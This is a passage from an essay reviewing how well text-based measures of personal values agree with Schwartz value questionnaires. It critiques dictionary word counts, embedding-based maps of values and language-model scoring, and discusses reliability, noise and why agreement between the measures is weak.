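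Averages over a whole group can mislead in the same way. In the picture stories, the average importance of the ten values correlated at 0.52 with their average importance in the questionnaires, mostly because students as a group put benevolence high and tradition low in both. In *Collective self-understanding*, Cork, Everson and colleagues (2022) chose to study groups, mapping 15 Reddit communities by features of writing style, such as pronouns and articles, in about 1.8 million comments. A community's position on the map was strongly related to its values. Averaging over thousands of writers removes a lot of noise, but also the differences between individual members.

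A map of values can be built from the wording of a questionnaire, without any text written by the people being measured. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used language models to embed each of the 57 items in a Schwartz questionnaire. Shared phrases such as "it is important to him" make the items look alike, so the researchers subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one. They then calculated how similar the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory were to one another. Across the 171 pairs of values, these similarities correlated at 0.74 with the correlations in people's answers from 49 countries. The map's two axes matched those of the map based on people's answers, with coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82.

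This works because people who agree with one statement tend to agree with others that have similar meanings. An item about obeying rules is close in meaning to an item about not annoying others, and a model can learn that from ordinary language. The items have the same embeddings whether a particular person loves tradition or hates it. The result is therefore evidence about which value dimensions exist and how they are related, but not about where any person falls on them. The same is true of the pleasantness direction that researchers found in text embeddings in 2023.

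The models' training data may also have included the questionnaire and the theory, since both are online. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they gave the models no information about what they were trying to reconstruct. In the 2026 version of the paper, the subtraction also widened the range of correlations for three personality questionnaires, so the method is not limited to values.

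### Do text scores predict behaviour better?

Text and questionnaire scores may agree only weakly because the questionnaire measures values poorly. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Values in Words* (2015) that people's own words are a better guide to their values than questionnaires. They collected the essays that Ponizovskiy and colleagues later reused. The 767 participants wrote for at least six minutes about their most important values and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also rated 57 values on a Schwartz questionnaire.

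Boyd and colleagues looked for words that tended to occur together, instead of starting from Schwartz's list. They found 16 themes in the essays about values, such as faith, honesty and work, and 27 activity themes in the essays about the past week, such as chores, gaming and family care. The value themes had correlations of at least 0.1 in either direction with 14 of the 27 activity themes, while the questionnaire scores did with only 6.

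The 16 text themes give 432 possible correlations with activities, compared with 270 for the ten questionnaire scores. But with 767 people, chance alone would produce only about 2.4 correlations of that size for the themes and 1.5 for the questionnaire scores, so the extra comparisons do not explain the difference.

A better explanation may be that the same person wrote both essays and the same program scored them. Someone who often writes "friend" or "enjoy" will tend to use the word in both, and the questionnaire has no such advantage. The activities were also self-reported. Boyd and colleagues note that these reports closely matched answers on a separate questionnaire about recent behaviour, which makes it less likely that people invented them. Records of what people did would still be a fairer test.

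One participant's essay shows how little evidence a word count can rest on. The 84-word essay scores 4.76 per cent for work, more than four times the average. That score comes from four words, which appear to be "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in "hoping for the best". Boyd and colleagues use this essay to argue that text reveals guiding principles that the questionnaire misses. Yet the questionnaire gave this person a very low score for power and a fairly high one for self-direction, which seems informative to me.

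They repeated the analysis on status updates by 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had completed the questionnaire. Again, the value themes were related to many more activities and interests than the questionnaire scores were. The researchers removed any words that appeared in both sets of themes. But here the scores for both sets came from the same updates, so anything else that affects a person's choice of words could still link them.

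### Language models as readers

A language model can avoid the crudest errors of word counting. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, give the example of a diary entry by a child who finds some money and hands it to a police officer. The English dictionary counts "money" towards the value of power. Ye and Xie's team instead use a language model to break the text into short statements, such as one about generously handing in the money. A second model decides which values each statement supports or opposes, and the team averages the results for each writer.

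Ye and colleagues tested the method on 791 blogs. They found that 86.6 per cent of the 48,888 judgements about single statements agreed with the blogger's overall score for that value, which they take as a sign of stability. However, the bloggers' average scores for most values were between about 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. If each judgement were simply for or against, an average of 0.75 would mean that about 87 per cent of judgements were in favour. Agreement this high could therefore arise even if all the bloggers had the same values.

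The method's scores for the four broad values barely correlated with the dictionary's (0.04, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.09). With 791 bloggers, correlations below about 0.07 are hard to distinguish from zero. Ye and colleagues treat the small positive correlations as support for their method and give examples in which the dictionary is clearly wrong. But if two methods applied to the same blogs give different results about who values what, at least one of them measures the bloggers' values poorly, and we can't tell which from the blogs alone.

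Their remaining test compared men and women. Women scored higher on benevolence (0.75 against 0.69) and men on stimulation (0.80 against 0.76), as in earlier questionnaire research. This is also a group difference, and it could reflect the topics men and women blogged about. None of the tests compared the scores with a blogger's own questionnaire answers, so they do not show whether the method measures an individual's values correctly.

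More recent work has mostly checked language models against human readers. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), GPT-4o named the value behind each option in Reddit users' dilemmas, and two of the study's authors accepted 92 per cent of 800 sampled answers. Nobody asked the users who had posted the dilemmas. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a response fits a given value profile. To justify this, the paper cites evidence that such models match the consensus of human readers better than individual readers do.

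A model that matches the consensus of readers is useful for judging what a text expresses, but all the readers could miss a motive, such as the concern about house prices behind the letter about the wetland. Testing whether a model can infer an author's values would require the author's own answers, or other evidence about the author, that neither the model nor the readers had seen.

### Why weak agreement does not prove ambiguity

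Identifiability concerns what unlimited text would reveal, and these studies used a few hundred or a few thousand words per person. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them. If a measure's reliability is the correlation between two repetitions of it, the standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of text score × reliability of questionnaire).

Estimates of the reliability of text-based value scores vary widely. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared posts that 1,235 bloggers had written about eight months apart. After adjusting for how many value words each person used overall, they found an average correlation of 0.32. Chen and Ye scored posts by 14,020 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, from the two weeks before and the two weeks after the Wuhan lockdown of January 2020. A user's earlier score for self-transcendence predicted the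 later one with a coefficient of 0.044. Chen and Ye describe their scores as stable over time because such coefficients were statistically significant, but the sample was so large that even a coefficient of 0.019 was significant.

Suppose the questionnaire's reliability is 0.75. The table shows what Chen and Ye's correlation of 0.19 would then imply.

| Assumed reliability of the text score | Highest correlation one could observe | True correlation implied by 0.19 |
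|---|---|---|
| 0.32, as in the blogs | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.044, as on Weibo | 0.18 | About 1 |

The same observed correlation could therefore mean that the text and the questionnaire measure rather different things, or that they measure the same thing and almost all the disagreement is noise. We can't tell from the table which explanation is closer to the truth, because neither reliability comes from the writing tasks and the lockdown probably changed what people wrote about.

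Word counts also discard most of what a text contains, so if a count correlates with a questionnaire at 0.19, another method might find a much stronger correlation using the same text. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Mukta, Ali and Mahmud, who combined many word categories to predict the questionnaire scores of 567 Facebook users and explained 13 to 21 per cent of the variation, equivalent to correlations of 0.36 to 0.46. Unless the researchers tested their formula on new users, some of this could be chance, because 70 irrelevant categories would on average seem to explain about 12 per cent of the variation among 567 people.

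Collecting more text from each person would help to separate noise from ambiguity. If the disagreement is mostly noise, agreement with the questionnaire should keep rising as the text gets longer. If agreement levels off well below the limit set by the questionnaire's own reliability, more text of that kind will not help. In Fischer and colleagues' results, average agreement was 0.07 in the group with about 490 words per person and 0.12 in the group with about 2,000, which may reflect such a rise. But the two groups wrote about different things, and with so few participants, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance.

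The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Cork and colleagues describe earlier research in which the same person wrote in different styles as a parent and as a feminist. A thousand posts from a parenting forum might therefore reveal less about someone's values than a hundred posts from ten different places.

A plateau would still not prove that the text contains too little information to identify the person's values, because the questionnaire could be inaccurate. People may not know their own values, or may describe themselves too favourably. Even values identified perfectly from text would differ from questionnaire answers that mostly reflected how the person wished to appear.

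### Why strong agreement would not prove uniqueness

Shared biases can also make two measures agree. Suppose each person's text score and questionnaire score both equal how much they value kindness plus how much they want to seem kind, and these two quantities are independent and have equal variance. The scores would correlate perfectly with each other, but each would correlate at only 0.71 with how much people value kindness. Adding a measure that is harder to distort, such as what people give up to help a stranger when nobody is watching, would expose the problem, although what people give up also depends on whether they think the help would work.

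Strong agreement on one value also doesn't show that a text score measures only that value. A score for tradition, for example, might correlate at 0.8 with both self-reported tradition and self-reported conformity. Psychologists therefore check that a score is more closely related to the value it is named after than to any other. Fischer and colleagues made this check and found no clear pattern in their first study, where many text scores correlated more strongly with some other value than with their own.

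A program that learns to predict questionnaire answers from text is trained on those answers, so its success would not show that the text alone is enough to identify people's values. It also would not show which hidden variables produced the text. The original coordinates of tradition and benevolence contain the same information as the twisted ones, so a flexible enough program could predict answers about tradition equally well from either.
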